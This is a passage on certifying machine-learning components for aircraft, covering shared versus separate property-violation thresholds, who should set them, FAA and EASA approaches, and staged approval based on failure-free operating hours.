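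If the threshold covers several properties, the authority must decide whether each one gets its own limit or all share a total. Suppose violations of ten properties may total at most 5% of inputs drawn from the same distribution. A network that violates property 2 on 2% of those inputs passes if the other nine add no more than 3%, but it would fail if each property had a separate limit of 0.5%. Testing each property at 99% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence that all ten conclusions are right.

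### Who decides

If developers set the threshold themselves, a developer whose network has a 2% violation rate could propose a limit of 2.5%. Levy and Perl want public deliberation before the authority sets the threshold, δ. Bodies such as ISO and EUROCAE would then turn the agreed value into technical standards. Levy and Perl acknowledge that no major jurisdiction has done this.

Aviation regulators currently limit how critical a network's task may be. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) contrasts EASA's approach, which starts with general guidance, with the FAA's, which starts with individual projects. One FAA project concerned a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is classified as level D, meaning that its failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether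 to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence for that use, including test results for the network's accuracy and reliability.

This approach provides experience at low risk, but it doesn't determine what evidence a more critical network would need. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the kinds of evidence that a certification process should consider, but they also don't say how much would be sufficient for a given level of criticality.

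Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that an authority could openly accept a less strict requirement for some systems, at least early in their service, and treat this as a social and political decision about risk. A limited release would provide some of the missing evidence. By their earlier formula, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has about a 99% chance of completing the next 100 hours without one, but a 50% chance of completing another 10,000. An authority could extend permission in small steps as the failure-free record grows, provided that the software and its traffic stay the same. It would still have to decide how much risk the people near the first aircraft should bear.
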